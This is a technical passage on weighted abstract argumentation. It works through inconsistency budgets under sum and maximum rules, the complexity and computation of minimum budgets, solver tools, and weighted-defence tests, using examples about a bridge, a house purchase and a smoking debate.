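Coste-Marquis and colleagues keep the definition of β-extensions but allow other functions in place of the sum. Such a function must meet three conditions: raising one weight never lowers the result, a list of zeros gives zero, and a single weight gives itself. The maximum meets all three. It turns the budget into a per-attack threshold, so the reasoner may discard any number of attacks of weight β or less, but none that are heavier.

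Their example is the cycle from the previous section, with attacks of weight 3, 4 and 5. They note that the sum and the maximum give the same grounded extensions at β = 3. Working through larger values of β shows where the two rules give different extensions.

| β | β-grounded extensions with a sum | β-grounded extensions with a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ∅, {a, b} | the same |
| 4 | ∅, {a, b}, {b, c} | the same |
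| 5 | ∅, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | the same and {a, b, c} |
| 12 | the same and {a, b, c} | no change from β = 5 |

Each two-member extension requires discarding only one attack, so it becomes acceptable at the same budget under both rules. The full set requires discarding all three attacks. Under the sum rule, the budget must be at least 12, the total of their weights. Under the maximum rule, a budget that covers the heaviest attack also covers the two lighter ones.

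Taking the maximum has the advantage of requiring only an order on the weights. We could relabel the weights 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2 and 100, relabel the threshold in the same way, and get the same extensions. The maximum therefore suits weights that are read as a ranking.

Taking the maximum also gives a tidier result in the voting cycle. It chooses B, because B's heaviest attack, at 0.6, is lighter than the heaviest attack on any other option. If x is the smallest majority, this rule always chooses B, because the other attack on B comes from a minority and so weighs less than 0.5. The paper's condition about the smallest majority therefore fits a maximum, although the paper applies its budget to a sum. Voting theorists call this rule minimax.

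### Ten objections of weight 1

Suppose ten unanswered objections, each with weight 1, attack the claim that lorries may use the bridge. As with the twenty objections in the previous section, a summed budget of 5 is too small to save the claim, but a per-attack threshold of 1 is high enough. Which verdict is better depends on how the objections are related.

If the inspectors made ten independent slips, each with a 5% chance of hiding a serious fault, the chance that at least one hid a fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Taking the maximum gives 5%, which is much too lenient, and taking the sum gives 50%, which is somewhat too strict. With twenty slips the sum is much too strict, at 100% against a true chance of 64%. The sum would be exact if we gave an objection with probability p the weight −ln(1 − p), because adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the chances that each objection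 fails. DF-QuAD, the scoring rule that Han and colleagues use in their debate system, also multiplies in this way. The joint force of all the attackers is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − v), where v is the force of each attacker.

The objections may instead all repeat one point, for example that the cover has the wrong date, that the date fell on a Sunday, that it disagrees with the page headers, and so on. Their combined weight should then be the maximum, because the sum would be ten times too high.

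The attacks may also be pieces of a single objection. The photograph of the cracked girder, which attacks the claim with weight 9, could be divided into nine attacks of weight 1, such as "there is a dark line in the picture", "the line crosses a weld" and "the weld is on the main girder". The maximum would then fall from 9 to 1, and a reasoner with a threshold of 1 could discard the whole objection. The sum would stay at 9 only if whoever divides the objection also divides its weight. If a judge instead scores each piece separately on a scale that starts at 1, a trivial objection split into six pieces has a total weight of 6 and exceeds a budget of 5.

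| Relation between the objections | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Somewhat too high, or exact with logarithmic weights | Far too low |
| Repetitions of one point | Far too high | Right |
| Pieces of one objection | Right if the pieces share its weight, otherwise too high | Too low |

Adding weights and taking their maximum can both be exploited. An objector gains under a sum by repeating the same objection. Under a maximum, an objector gains by combining many complaints into one, and a defender gains by splitting a serious objection into smaller ones.

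No function of the weights alone can distinguish ten independent objections from ten repetitions of one objection, because both consist of ten attacks with weight 1. Telling them apart requires either merging the repetitions before combining the weights or assigning weights to whole sets of attacks.

Some systems compromise by capping the total penalty. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026), which analyses arguments about disaster policy, uses a language model to count the contradictions that involve an argument. The argument's logic score is 1.0 with no contradictions, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with two or more. Contradictions after the second therefore have no effect, whether they repeat one fault or come from independent faults. The system averages the logic score with four others, so contradictions can lower an argument's starting score by at most 0.14.

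Direct comparisons of the two rules are rare. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking the arguments in a debate, compares them on small artificial graphs. It tests each method against rankings that a sound method should respect, such as placing an argument with no attackers above one that has some. A score based on the sum of incoming weights broke 22.8% of these requirements, and one based on the heaviest incoming attack broke 29.0%. Counting the attackers without weights broke 23.3%. A formula that also credited each argument with attacks on its attackers broke only 4.2%. The requirements come from the paper's own idea of a well-defended argument, so they were bound to favour methods that consider defence. Still, on these graphs the choice between sum and maximum mattered much less than whether the method accounted for attacks on attackers.

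### Weights from facts and data

Baldi and colleagues derive the weights of attacks from the facts behind them. They work in assumption-based argumentation, where an argument is a chain of rules that starts from facts and from assumptions that others may challenge. In their main example, a care robot has medicine for a patient who refuses to take it. The assumptions are two ethical principles, to respect the patient's autonomy and to act for the patient's good. The weighted facts are the risk of physical harm, at 7 out of 10, and the patient's refusal, at 9. Baldi and colleagues don't rank the principles, because they want to avoid deciding in advance which matters more.

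The calculation has two steps.

1. An attack is as heavy as the weakest fact in the attacking argument. The argument against each principle uses both facts, so both attacks weigh min(7, 9) = 7.
2. Discarded attacks combine by a maximum. Discarding both therefore costs 7, where a sum would make it 14.

With a budget of 7, one stable extension can contain both principles. It supports giving the medicine, with weight 7, and not giving it, with weight 9. Baldi and colleagues take the difference as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal, which a human operator may override. The attack weights were equal and played no part in this recommendation, which came from the weights of the two actions.

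In this scheme the weight of an attack depends only on the argument that makes it, so an argument attacks all its targets with equal weight. This removes one of the main reasons for weighting attacks. The scheme also gives too much weight to objections that are true but trivial. Nobody doubts that the bridge report has the wrong date, so that objection would get a weight of 10. A modeller could add the premise that a wrong date discredits the findings and give it a weight of 1. Taking the minimum would then reduce the attack's weight to 1, but only because the modeller supplied that number.

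Weights can also come from data. Vilone and Longo (2023), in *An examination of the effect of the inconsistency budget*, trained neural networks on five public datasets and extracted if-then rules that imitate the networks' predictions. Each rule is an argument, and rules that conflict attack each other. They weigh an attack by taking the cases that both rules cover and finding the difference between the number that support one rule and the number that support the other. The unit is therefore a case, but adding the weights can still mislead, because a case that several rules cover may count towards several attacks.

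They used the budget to remove the weakest attacks and varied it from 10% to 90%. Most of their eight measures of rule quality hardly changed, but some shifted on some datasets once the budget passed 50%, where the number of removed attacks rose sharply. The method that then ranked the rules ignored the weights of the remaining attacks, so the experiment shows the effect of deleting attacks but provides little evidence about whether the weights were good.

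### Weights from language models

Language models can now score attacks directly, though the scores mean different things in different systems. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts arguments, attacks and supports from the text of a debate. It bases the strengths on the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output, and reports that this gives a more meaningful spread of values than asking the model for a number. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in what it has extracted. If the model assigned a high probability to the objection about the date attacking the claim about the bridge, the attack would be strong however little the date mattered.

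The scores of Han and colleagues measure how valid an attack is, which is closer to what a budget needs. One of their cases shows that ignoring an attack can hurt the claim it defends, as with the blurred photograph of the girder. Their system had to predict whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport would gain more support from a debate's audience. It gave that outcome a score of 0.5261, just above the cut-off of 0.5, and was right. Two of the attacks weakened arguments against that outcome. When the researchers set the weights of those two attacks to zero, the score fell to 0.4918 and the prediction became wrong.

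A different approach starts from a desired verdict and works back to the weights. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) considers a user who disagrees with a computed film rating of 0.827 and wants 0.3, and looks for changes to the weights on attacks and supports that would produce the lower rating. This helps identify which weights a disagreement depends on. It would be a poor way to set weights for a budget, since a reasoner could give unwelcome objections weights low enough to be disregarded within the budget.

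Misra and colleagues give the clearest view of how raw model scores behave when they accumulate. Their models score every ordered pair of arguments in a debate by how strongly the first contradicts or attacks the second. They checked the scores on 12 web pages of human-written debate, where each point has a counterpoint written to answer it. Averaged over six models, the counterpoints scored 0.756 as attacks on their points, while all the other arguments on the page scored 0.382.

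Two of those background scores add up to more than the score of a real counterpoint. The pages had about 25 arguments each, so the background attacks on a typical point sum to almost 9. Some of these attacks are real, since half of each page argues the other side. But a summed budget large enough to discard them all would be more than ten times the counterpoint's score. A per-attack threshold works little better. The counterpoint was the highest-scoring attack on only 23.1% of the points, so for most of the others, a threshold high enough to discard every background attack would discard the counterpoint too.

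## The smallest budget a claim needs and how to compute it

So far, we have fixed the budget β first and then determined which arguments are credulously accepted. We can also start from a claim and find the smallest β at which it is credulously accepted. This shows how much inconsistency each claim requires before we decide how much to tolerate. The smallest β is easy to compute when the arguments form a tree, but often very hard otherwise.

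### How much must be overlooked

The minimum budget of an argument x is the smallest β at which x belongs to some β-grounded extension:

minimum budget of x = min {wt(R, w) : R ⊆ A and x is in the grounded extension of (X, A \ R)}.

The minimum budget for an argument x is the total weight of the lightest set of attacks that a reasoner must discard to accept x. An argument in Dung's grounded extension has a minimum budget of 0. When the only objection to the bridge claim is the wrong date, with weight 1, the claim's minimum budget is 1. The minimum budget cannot exceed the total weight of the attacks on x, because discarding them all leaves x with no attackers. It can be much lower, because discarding an attack further back may take less weight and let a reply to an objection stand.

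Dunne and colleagues rank arguments by minimum budget, preferring those that need less. Suppose that in the house example the subsidence argument attacks the location argument with weight 10, and the reverse attack has weight 1. The minimum budget is then 10 for buying and 1 for not buying. The family does not have to choose a value of β to see that buying requires it to overlook more attack weight.

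They also suggest a second ranking, which fixes β and counts the β-grounded extensions that contain an argument. The two rankings can differ. In their eight-argument example, a₃ has a minimum budget of 1 and a₄ has a minimum budget of 2, so a₃ ranks higher by minimum budget. But at β = 3, a₄ is in two of the four extensions and a₃ is in only one. The count seems less meaningful than the minimum budget because it depends on how many ways there are to discard attacks elsewhere in the system.

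The smallest budget is easy to compute for some semantics. To make a particular set S admissible, we must discard every attack between members of S and every attack on a member from an outsider that S does not attack back. The smallest budget is the sum of those attacks' weights. The grounded extension is harder because there may be several ways to get an argument into it, each requiring its own budget.

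### A recursion for trees

Suppose the arguments form a tree with the claim at its root, so that every other argument attacks exactly one argument. We can then compute the minimum budget using two numbers for each argument x: accept(x), the least total weight of attacks we must discard for x to be in the grounded extension, and defeat(x), the least we must discard for x to be out of it.

To accept x, we have to deal with each of its attackers. For an attacker u there are two options. We can discard its attack on x, which costs w(u, x), or we can keep that attack and make sure that u is out, which costs defeat(u). We take the cheaper option for each attacker and add up the results:

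accept(x) = Σ min(w(u, x), defeat(u)), summed over the attackers u of x.

To defeat u, we need one accepted argument that attacks it, so we choose the attacker that is cheapest to accept:

defeat(u) = min accept(v), taken over the attackers v of u.

If nothing attacks u, then accept(u) is 0 and defeat(u) is infinite. We can add the budgets because the branches of a tree share no attacks, so discarding an attack in one branch doesn't affect the others.

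As an example, take five arguments about the bridge.

- c, the claim: lorries may use the bridge.
- o₁ attacks c with weight 1: the inspection report has the wrong date.
- o₂ attacks c with weight 6: a photograph shows a crack in a girder.
- r attacks o₂ with weight 5: an engineer examined the girder and found only a scratch.
- t attacks r with weight 2: the engineer stayed for just ten minutes.

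Nobody has answered o₁ or t. We start with the arguments that have no attackers and work towards the claim.

| Argument | Cost of accepting it | Cost of defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | ∞ |
| o₁ | 0 | ∞ |
| r | min(2, ∞) = 2 | accept(t) = 0 |
| o₂ | min(5, 0) = 0 | accept(r) = 2 |
| c | min(1, ∞) + min(6, 2) = 3 | min(0, 0) = 0 |

Claim c needs a budget of at least 3. The reasoner disregards the objection about the wrong date, which has weight 1, and the complaint about the engineer's short visit, which has weight 2. The engineer's finding then stands and defeats the objection about the crack. Disregarding both direct attacks on c instead would take a budget of 7.

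Some of the weights don't affect this result. The answer would still be 3 if r's attack on o₂ weighed 0.1 instead of 5, because we keep that attack, or if o₂'s attack on c weighed 600 instead of 6. The weight of o₂'s attack matters only when discarding that attack uses less of the budget than defeating o₂. For example, if t's attack on r weighed 8, we would discard o₂'s attack on c instead, and the minimum budget would be 7.

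The second column gives defeat(x), the least weight that puts x out, which is also the smallest budget at which x stops being sceptically accepted. For the first patient considering bypass surgery, this is the threshold of 94.9 that we found earlier. In a tree, every argument has a 0 in at least one of the two columns, because it is already either in or out before we discard anything.

The smallest budget needed to accept the claim and the smallest needed to defeat it together distinguish the three bridge cases, which no single budget could handle. When the objection is slight and has no reply, accepting the claim takes a budget of 1 and defeating it takes 0. When that objection has a strong reply, the budgets are 0 and 9. When the objection is grave and the reply is slight, they are 0 and 1. The claim therefore looks stronger in the third case than in the first, but a sensible engineer would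 trust it more in the first, because the budgets ignore the weight of the grave objection.

If we replace the budget with a per-attack threshold, the only change to the recursion is that we take the maximum of the values for x's attackers instead of their sum. In the example, this gives max(1, 2) = 2.

### Why the general problem is hard

When the attack graph is not a tree, two arguments may rely on the same third argument, so discarding an attack for one purpose can affect others. We could try every set of attacks, but the number of sets doubles with each additional attack. Twenty attacks have about a million subsets, which a computer can check quickly, but forty have more than a trillion.

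We can quickly check a proposed list of attacks to discard by adding up their weights, deleting them and running the grounded loop. Yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers we can check quickly from such evidence, which Dvořák and Dunne call a witness, belong to the class NP. Dunne and colleagues proved that deciding whether an argument is in some β-grounded extension is NP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

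The problem stays NP-complete for systems without cycles, which is surprising because those systems are easy when β is 0. The proof translates instances of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into argument systems. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "p or q or not s". The question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

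1. For each variable p, make a chain of three arguments, in which p₀ attacks p₁ and p₁ attacks p₂. The first of these attacks has weight 1.
2. For each clause, make an argument that attacks a final argument φ.
3. If a clause contains p, let p₁ attack the clause's argument. If it contains "not p", let p₂ attack it.
4. Give every attack a weight of n + 1, apart from the ones with weight 1 in the first step, and set β to n.

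The budget lets us discard any subset of the n light attacks, but none of the heavy ones. If we keep p₀'s attack on p₁, then p₁ is out and p₂ is in, which represents p being false. If we discard it, p₁ is in and p₂ is out, which represents p being true. A clause's argument is out exactly when one of its literals is true, and φ is in exactly when all the clauses' arguments are out. So φ is in some β-grounded extension if and only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

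A small example has two variables, p and q, and two clauses, "p or q" and "not p or not q". Real instances have three literals in each clause, but the construction is the same. The heavy attacks weigh 3 and β is 2.

| Light attacks discarded | True variables | Clause that fails | Is φ accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | "p or q" | No |
| p₀ on p₁ | p | None | Yes |
| q₀ on q₁ | q | None | Yes |
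| Both | p and q | "not p or not q" | No |

The minimum budget of φ is 1, the smallest number of variables that must be true. The difficulty comes from cases like the last row, where discarding one attack makes φ accepted, but discarding a second means it is no longer accepted. We therefore can't simply discard attacks one by one until the claim is accepted.

Sceptical acceptance is coNP-complete. We can show hardness by adding one more argument, ψ, which only φ attacks, with weight n + 1. A β-grounded extension leaves ψ out exactly when it contains φ, so ψ is in every β-grounded extension if and only if no choice of truth values satisfies the clauses. A "no" answer can be checked quickly, because a single set of discarded attacks that stays within the budget and removes the argument from the grounded extension refutes the claim.

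Dunne and colleagues also show that credulous acceptance under a budget remains NP-complete even if the system has no cycles, can be drawn without crossing lines, and has no argument that attacks more than two others or is attacked by more than two. The same is true if every attack is mutual. When all attacks are mutual, credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics is easy and the ordinary grounded extension is always empty, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing which attacks to discard.

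A per-attack threshold doesn't make the problem easier in general either. In the 3-SAT translation, a threshold of 1, like a budget of n, allows any number of the light attacks to be ignored but none of the heavy ones. The same proof therefore shows that credulous acceptance under a threshold is NP-complete.

### From a yes-or-no test to an exact number

A given β is the minimum budget if β is enough and every smaller budget fails. Checking the first condition is an NP question, and checking the second is a coNP question. Dunne and colleagues prove that checking both is complete for Dᵖ, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question.

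Computing the minimum budget is complete for the class FPᴺᴾ. A fast program could do it with the help of an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers any NP question in a single step, and no problem that can be solved this way is essentially harder. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, is in the same class.

The program finds the minimum budget by binary search between 0 and the total weight of the attacks on the claim. At each step, it queries the oracle to check whether the midpoint is enough. If so, the search continues in the lower half, and if not, in the upper half.

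The published version stops when the interval is narrower than the lightest attack, which is sometimes too early. For the claim c in the tree above, the interval starts at 0 to 7. The search first tries the midpoint, 3.5, which is enough, and then 1.75 and 2.625, which are both too small. The interval from 2.625 to 3.5 is narrower than 1, the lightest weight, so the program returns 3.5 instead of 3. If all the weights are whole numbers, we can fix this by continuing until the interval is narrower than 1 and rounding its upper end down.

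The proof of this hardness result uses weights that double from one variable to the next, so they become enormous. Dunne and colleagues say that an attack with a weight of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would hardly be meaningful in a system of 1,000 arguments, so they look at systems in which no weight is much larger than the number of arguments. With 1,000 arguments, the minimum budget is then below two million, and for whole-number weights about 21 questions to the oracle are enough to find it, though each question is still NP-complete.

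In practice, a solver has to replace the oracle. The same paper formulates the search as an integer program, which is a list of linear inequalities over whole-number variables together with a total to minimise. Good general software exists for such programs. For each argument, a variable records whether it is in. For each attack, one variable records whether the reasoner discards it, and another records whether it is "dead", meaning that the reasoner has discarded it or its source is out. An argument is in exactly when all the attacks on it are dead. The claim must be in, and the program minimises the total weight of the discarded attacks. On the tree, it would discard the attacks from o₁ and t. The attack from o₂ would be dead without adding to the total, because o₂ is out.

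These inequalities are correct for a system without cycles but can give too low an answer when there are cycles. In the house example, if we require the argument for buying to be in, the program can label the subsidence argument out because the argument for buying attacks it. The subsidence argument's attack then has no effect, so the argument for buying is in and the program returns a budget of 0. The true minimum budget is the full weight of the subsidence attack, since the grounded extension of the original system is empty. The inequalities describe stable extensions, which coincide with the grounded extension only in special cases such as systems without cycles. One repair would be to add a variable for the round in which the grounded loop settles each argument, and to require that an argument's status depend only on arguments settled earlier. This rules out circular justifications like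 the one for buying.

### A discard that two replies share

Dunne and colleagues claim one general class of easy cases. Their Proposition 16 states that a computer can find the minimum budget in polynomial time whenever the system has no cycles and is bipartite, meaning that the arguments split into two camps with no attacks inside either. Many debates look like this, with one camp for the claim and one against it. The proof uses a recursion much like the one for trees. It allows for a single reply that answers two objections, but not for anything that two separate replies share further back.

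Two objections, u₁ and u₂, attack a claim y. The reply y₁ attacks u₁, and the reply y₃ attacks u₂. Argument a₁ attacks y₁, and a₃ attacks y₃. Another argument s, perhaps the inspector's signed log, attacks both a₁ and a₃. A minor objection z attacks s with weight 1, and every other attack has weight 10.

The camps are {y, y₁, y₃, s} and {u₁, u₂, a₁, a₃, z}, and there are no cycles, so the proposition applies. The recursion runs as follows.

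1. Accepting s costs 1, because we have to discard z's attack.
2. Accepting y₁ costs min(10, 1) = 1, because accepting s defeats the critic a₁.
3. Accepting y₃ also costs 1, for the same reason.
4. Accepting y costs 1 + 1 = 2, because both objections need an answer.

But the 1 in the second step and the 1 in the third count the same discarded attack. Once we discard z's attack, s is in, both critics are out, both replies are in, both objections are out, and y is in, so the true minimum budget is 1.

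No fast method, including a corrected version of the recursion, can be right for all these systems unless every problem in NP has a fast method. The hitting set problem shows this. It is a standard NP-complete problem that asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of each set on a list. Let each set be an objection to the claim, and let each element be a source that answers every objection whose set contains it. Each source faces one unanswered quibble of weight 1, and all the other attacks are too heavy to be worth discarding. To accept the claim, we must overlook enough quibbles for every objection to have an answer, so the minimum budget is the size of the smallest hitting set. Attacks run only between two groups, with the sources and the claim in one and the objections and quibbles in the other, and there are no cycles.

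For example, if the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, any two sources answer all three objections, so the minimum budget is 2. The tree recursion would give 3, because it adds up the budget for each objection separately. Dvořák and Dunne refer readers to the 2010 paper for the complexity of weighted systems without mentioning the error.

In a bipartite system without cycles, the recursion may overestimate the minimum budget but never underestimates it. Discarding an attack on one member of the claim's camp never harms another member, so we can always combine the discards that the recursion selects, and their total weight may be lower than the sum it computes. In other systems, the recursion can badly underestimate the budget. Suppose u₁ and u₂ attack the claim y, s attacks both u₁ and v, and v attacks u₂. Another argument, z, attacks s with weight 1, and all the other attacks have weight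 10. Defeating u₁ through s requires a budget of 1, to discard z's attack. Defeating u₂ through v requires no budget, because z already defeats s, so v stands. The recursion adds these to get 1, but this assumes that s is accepted when we defeat u₁ and defeated when we defeat u₂. The true minimum budget is 10, the weight of u₁'s attack on y, which we discard instead.

The recursion is therefore safe only for trees, or for systems we can show behave like trees. In bipartite systems, a per-attack threshold is easier to compute with than a total budget. We can discard every attack on the claim's camp that the threshold permits, run the grounded loop once, and check whether the claim is in. We don't need to choose among these attacks, because discarding them can't hurt the claim and doesn't add to a total.

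### What solvers can do

Hardness results describe the worst case, and many actual systems are easier. In any system, an attack can affect the claim only if a chain of attacks leads from it to the claim, and a minimum-weight set of attacks to disregard never includes one that weighs more than all the direct attacks on the claim combined. Ruling out attacks on these two grounds may leave few enough candidates to check one by one.

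For larger systems, Bistarelli and Santini built ConArg, which uses constraint programming. The solver assigns values to variables one at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks a rule. Each argument is a variable with the value 1 if it is in the extension and 0 if not. The user enters β, and the tool can list the β-grounded extensions or test credulous and sceptical acceptance. To test credulous acceptance, it fixes the argument's value at 1 and stops at the first extension it finds.

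They tested it on random networks of 16 to 64 arguments, built to resemble social networks. The number of β-grounded extensions grew roughly tenfold each time they raised the budget by one, from 1 to 4. Networks of 64 arguments had more than nine times as many extensions at β = 4 as at β = 3. Listing every extension is therefore a poor way to find a minimum budget. Yes-or-no questions were much faster to answer, at least without weights. On unweighted networks of 100 arguments, checking whether a set was a preferred extension took about a millisecond on a laptop, although that problem is coNP-complete. Listing all the admissible sets reached the three-minute limit at 40 or more arguments in one of the two kinds of network.

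These results suggest that binary search, using a solver to check each budget, could work on systems of moderate size. But the published figures for β-grounded extensions are solution counts, not running times, so they don't show how long the search would take. ConArg also has an option to test whether a budget is minimal. As Bistarelli and Santini describe it, the test compares a set of arguments with the other extensions at the same β, which would not show whether a smaller β was enough.

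Another option is answer-set programming, in which the user writes logical rules that describe a solution and a general solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. ASPARTIX, a tool from TU Wien, uses it to compute extensions of unweighted systems and also handles systems that add preferences between arguments, values, or support. Bistarelli and Santini noted in 2012 that ASPARTIX could not solve weighted systems. On three unweighted tasks that required listing every extension of one kind, ConArg took 65% to 74% less time than ASPARTIX.

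Answer-set programming suits budget problems well. Dvořák and Dunne advise translating an argumentation problem into a language whose solvers handle problems of about the same difficulty. Simpler answer-set programs, which allow no alternatives in a rule's conclusion, are at the level of NP and coNP, as are credulous and sceptical acceptance under a budget. Many answer-set solvers can also minimise a total weight. Dvořák and Dunne observe that researchers have rarely studied problems whose answer is a number, such as the minimum budget, compared with yes-or-no problems.

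### How large a budget to allow

Someone who wants a verdict still has to choose β. Coste-Marquis and colleagues propose the smallest value that yields a non-empty extension. They see obtaining these extensions as the whole purpose of relaxing attacks, and consider much larger budgets uninteresting because they allow almost anything.

For the grounded semantics this value is easy to compute, even though the minimum budget of a particular claim is not. The grounded loop starts only if some argument has no attackers, so we can add up the weights of the attacks on each argument and take the smallest total. In the eight-argument example this is 1, the weight of the only attack on a₅. In the Condorcet example it is 0.9, the total weight of the attacks on option B. In the house example it is the weight of the weaker attack, and the family concludes it should not buy.

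Dunne and colleagues prove that in a system of n arguments, this value is never more than 1/n of the total weight of all the attacks. The attacks on each argument weigh 1/n of the total on average, and those on the least attacked argument cannot weigh more than the average. With 10 arguments and a total weight of 100, a budget of 10 is always enough to accept something. They also show that no smaller limit would hold for every system. Suppose one argument attacks each of the others with weight 1, and each of the others attacks it with weight 1/(n − 1). The attacks on each argument then add up to 1, which is exactly 1/n of the system's total weight of n.

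The limit does not apply to any particular claim. If every attack in a system is an unanswered objection to the same claim, that claim's minimum budget is the total weight of all the attacks.

The rule of the smallest useful budget has the same weakness, because it stops raising the budget as soon as any argument is accepted. In the bridge example, nothing attacks the objection about the date, so the grounded extension is already non-empty at β = 0. The rule therefore keeps β at 0 and rejects the claim, however slight the objection. Adding one unrelated, uncontested argument to the house example would also bring β down to 0 and leave the family without advice again. The rule can resolve deadlocks in which every argument has an attacker, but it can't be used to disregard a trivial objection that nobody has answered.

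A second approach is to compute the minimum budgets of all the claims that matter and look for a gap. Suppose a report makes four separate claims about the bridge, each facing its own unanswered objections, and their minimum budgets are 1, 2, 2 and 9. Any budget from 2 up to just below 9 accepts the first three claims, taken one at a time, and rejects the fourth. The exact choice within that range hardly matters, which helps when the weights are rough. To accept the first three claims in the same extension, β must cover the objections to all of them, so it must be at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A budget of 6 or 7 would then be a reasonable choice.

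There may be no gap, however, and a gap means little if the weights only rank the attacks. Relabelling "serious" from 3 to 10 creates a gap without changing anyone's opinion of the objections. A reasoner who sees the smallest budget each claim needs before choosing β can also set β just high enough to accept a favoured claim or just too low to accept an unwelcome one. The reasoner could guard against this by committing in advance to a rule for finding the gap, but the rule would not give a clear answer for every system.

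If the weights have a real unit, the reasoner can choose β in that unit before seeing how large a budget each claim needs. In the surgery example, the weights are expected penalties, so β is the expected loss the doctors are willing to ignore. If the weights are votes, β is the number of votes a group is willing to set aside, and the group can agree on it before anyone counts.

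## Tolerated conflict and defences that must be strong enough

No inconsistency budget gave a sensible verdict in all three bridge cases, because a reasoner who may discard a weak objection may also discard a weak reply. A reasoner can instead use attack weights to allow a limited weight of attacks between arguments accepted together, or to require a reply to be strong enough to match the attack it answers. Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini (2017) developed both uses together in *A Novel Weighted Defence and Its Relaxation in Abstract Argumentation*.

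### Accepting arguments that attack each other

The conflict weight of a set S is the total weight of the attacks between its own members:

conflict(S) = Σ w(a, b), summed over every attack (a, b) with both a and b in S.

A conflict allowance α is a non-negative number that caps this weight. A set is α-admissible if its conflict weight is at most α and it defends its members against every attack from outside the set. An α-preferred extension is an α-admissible set that no larger α-admissible set contains. An α-stable extension is an α-admissible set that attacks every argument outside it and would stop being α-admissible if we added any of them. When α is 0, these are Dung's original notions.

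The unanswered objection O about the date attacks the bridge claim C with weight 1. With an allowance of 1, the set {O, C} is admissible, since its conflict weight is 1 and no other arguments exist. It is therefore the only preferred extension, and C is sceptically accepted. With a budget of 1, C was not sceptically accepted, because {O} remained an extension. With the allowance, {O} is still admissible but no longer preferred, because {O, C} contains it.

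Apart from this preference for larger sets, the allowance is stricter than the budget. If a set is α-admissible, a reasoner with a budget of α could discard the attacks inside it and get an admissible set in the ordinary sense. The reverse is not true, because a budget also covers attacks from arguments that the reasoner rejects. In the house example, where the attacks have weights 10 and 1, a budget of 1 allows {α₂}, the argument against buying, as a grounded extension. An allowance of 1 changes nothing there, because accepting both arguments would take an allowance of 11 and accepting either one alone involves no conflict.

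Raising the allowance never makes an admissible set inadmissible, so the set of credulously accepted arguments under the preferred semantics can only gain members. Sceptical acceptance can be gained or lost. Suppose R, the inspector's signed log, attacks O with weight 9. The only preferred extension is {R, C} until the allowance reaches 9, when {R, O} becomes a second one and C is no longer sceptically accepted. At 10, {R, O, C} is the only preferred extension, so C is sceptically accepted again, along with R and O.

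### "I like turtles"

Bistarelli and colleagues tried the allowance on an invented online debate from Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*. It has five arguments:

- a: governments should ban smoking.
- b: governments should not interfere with the right to smoke.
- c: smoking is a matter of free choice, so a ban would violate citizens' rights.
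- d: research shows that smoking is highly addictive, so it is not a matter of free choice and governments should ban it.
- e: I like turtles.

The remark about turtles, which represents a troll's contribution, attacks a. Users vote for or against each attack, and its weight is the share of votes in its favour, on a scale of ten.

| Attack | Weight |
|---|---|
| a on b | 9 |
| b on a | 7 |
| c on a | 8 |
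| d on b | 8.5 |
| d on c | 9 |
| e on a | 1 |

The troll's remark about turtles, e, got 19 votes in favour and 1 against because people didn't object to its content, but its attack got 4 in favour and 36 against. If people could vote only on arguments, e would be the strongest argument in the debate, which is a good reason to weight attacks separately.

Nothing attacks d or e. Without an allowance, d defeats b and c, and e defeats a, so the only stable extension is {d, e}. A remark about turtles thus leaves the debate with no verdict on the ban itself. With an allowance of 1, the only stable extension is {a, d, e}. This restores the main claim and keeps e, as Bistarelli and colleagues want, because they regard only the attack as bogus. The graded method used by Eğilmez and colleagues, which scores each argument, also restores most of a's strength.

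The choice of allowance is easy here. Under ordinary defence, {a, d, e} is the only stable extension for every allowance from 1 up to but not including 8.5. At 8.5, {b, d, e} also becomes stable, so one acceptable position includes both the claim that governments should ban smoking and the claim that they should not interfere with it. At 9, {c, d, e} becomes stable as well, although d was written to refute c.

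But the voters had largely settled the outcome before anyone set an allowance. Nine in ten had already dismissed the attack, and the next weakest attack was seven times as heavy. A debate in which voters were divided about a misleading objection would be a much harder test.

### Three tests of a strong enough defence

In Dung's theory, any attack on an attacker counts as a defence, however weak the attack is. Researchers have proposed three tests that use the weights to decide whether a set S defends an argument x against an attacker b.

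1. **One defender.** Some single member c of S attacks b at least as strongly as b attacks x: w(c, b) ≥ w(b, x).
2. **Combined defenders.** The attacks on b from all the members of S together weigh at least as much as b's attack on x: Σ w(c, b) ≥ w(b, x), summed over c in S.
3. **Combined defenders against combined attacks.** The attacks on b from S weigh at least as much as everything b directs at S and x together: Σ w(c, b) ≥ Σ w(b, y), summed over c in S on the left and over y in S ∪ {x} on the right.

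The one-defender test goes back to a framework from 2008. *Operations on admissible attack scenarios*, by Martínez, García and Simari, restates that framework's definitions. A defender is strong, normal or weak if its attack is stronger than, equal to or weaker than the attack it answers, and unqualified if the two attacks cannot be compared. The reasoner decides which kinds to count, and counting only strong and normal defenders gives the one-defender test. *Acceptability semantics accounting for strength of attacks in argumentation*, by Cayrol, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex, excludes only weak defenders. Neither version needs numbers, so both work with weights that only rank attacks.

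Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed the combined-defenders test in 2012. They objected that the one-defender test rejects an argument whenever no single defender is strong enough, even if the argument has many defenders. Bistarelli and colleagues then objected that the combined-defenders test adds up the replies but takes each attack separately, and they proposed a test that adds up both.

A graph in *ConArg: A Tool for Classical and Weighted Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini, 2016) separates the three. Two outside arguments, a and f, attack the set S = {b, c, d, e}.

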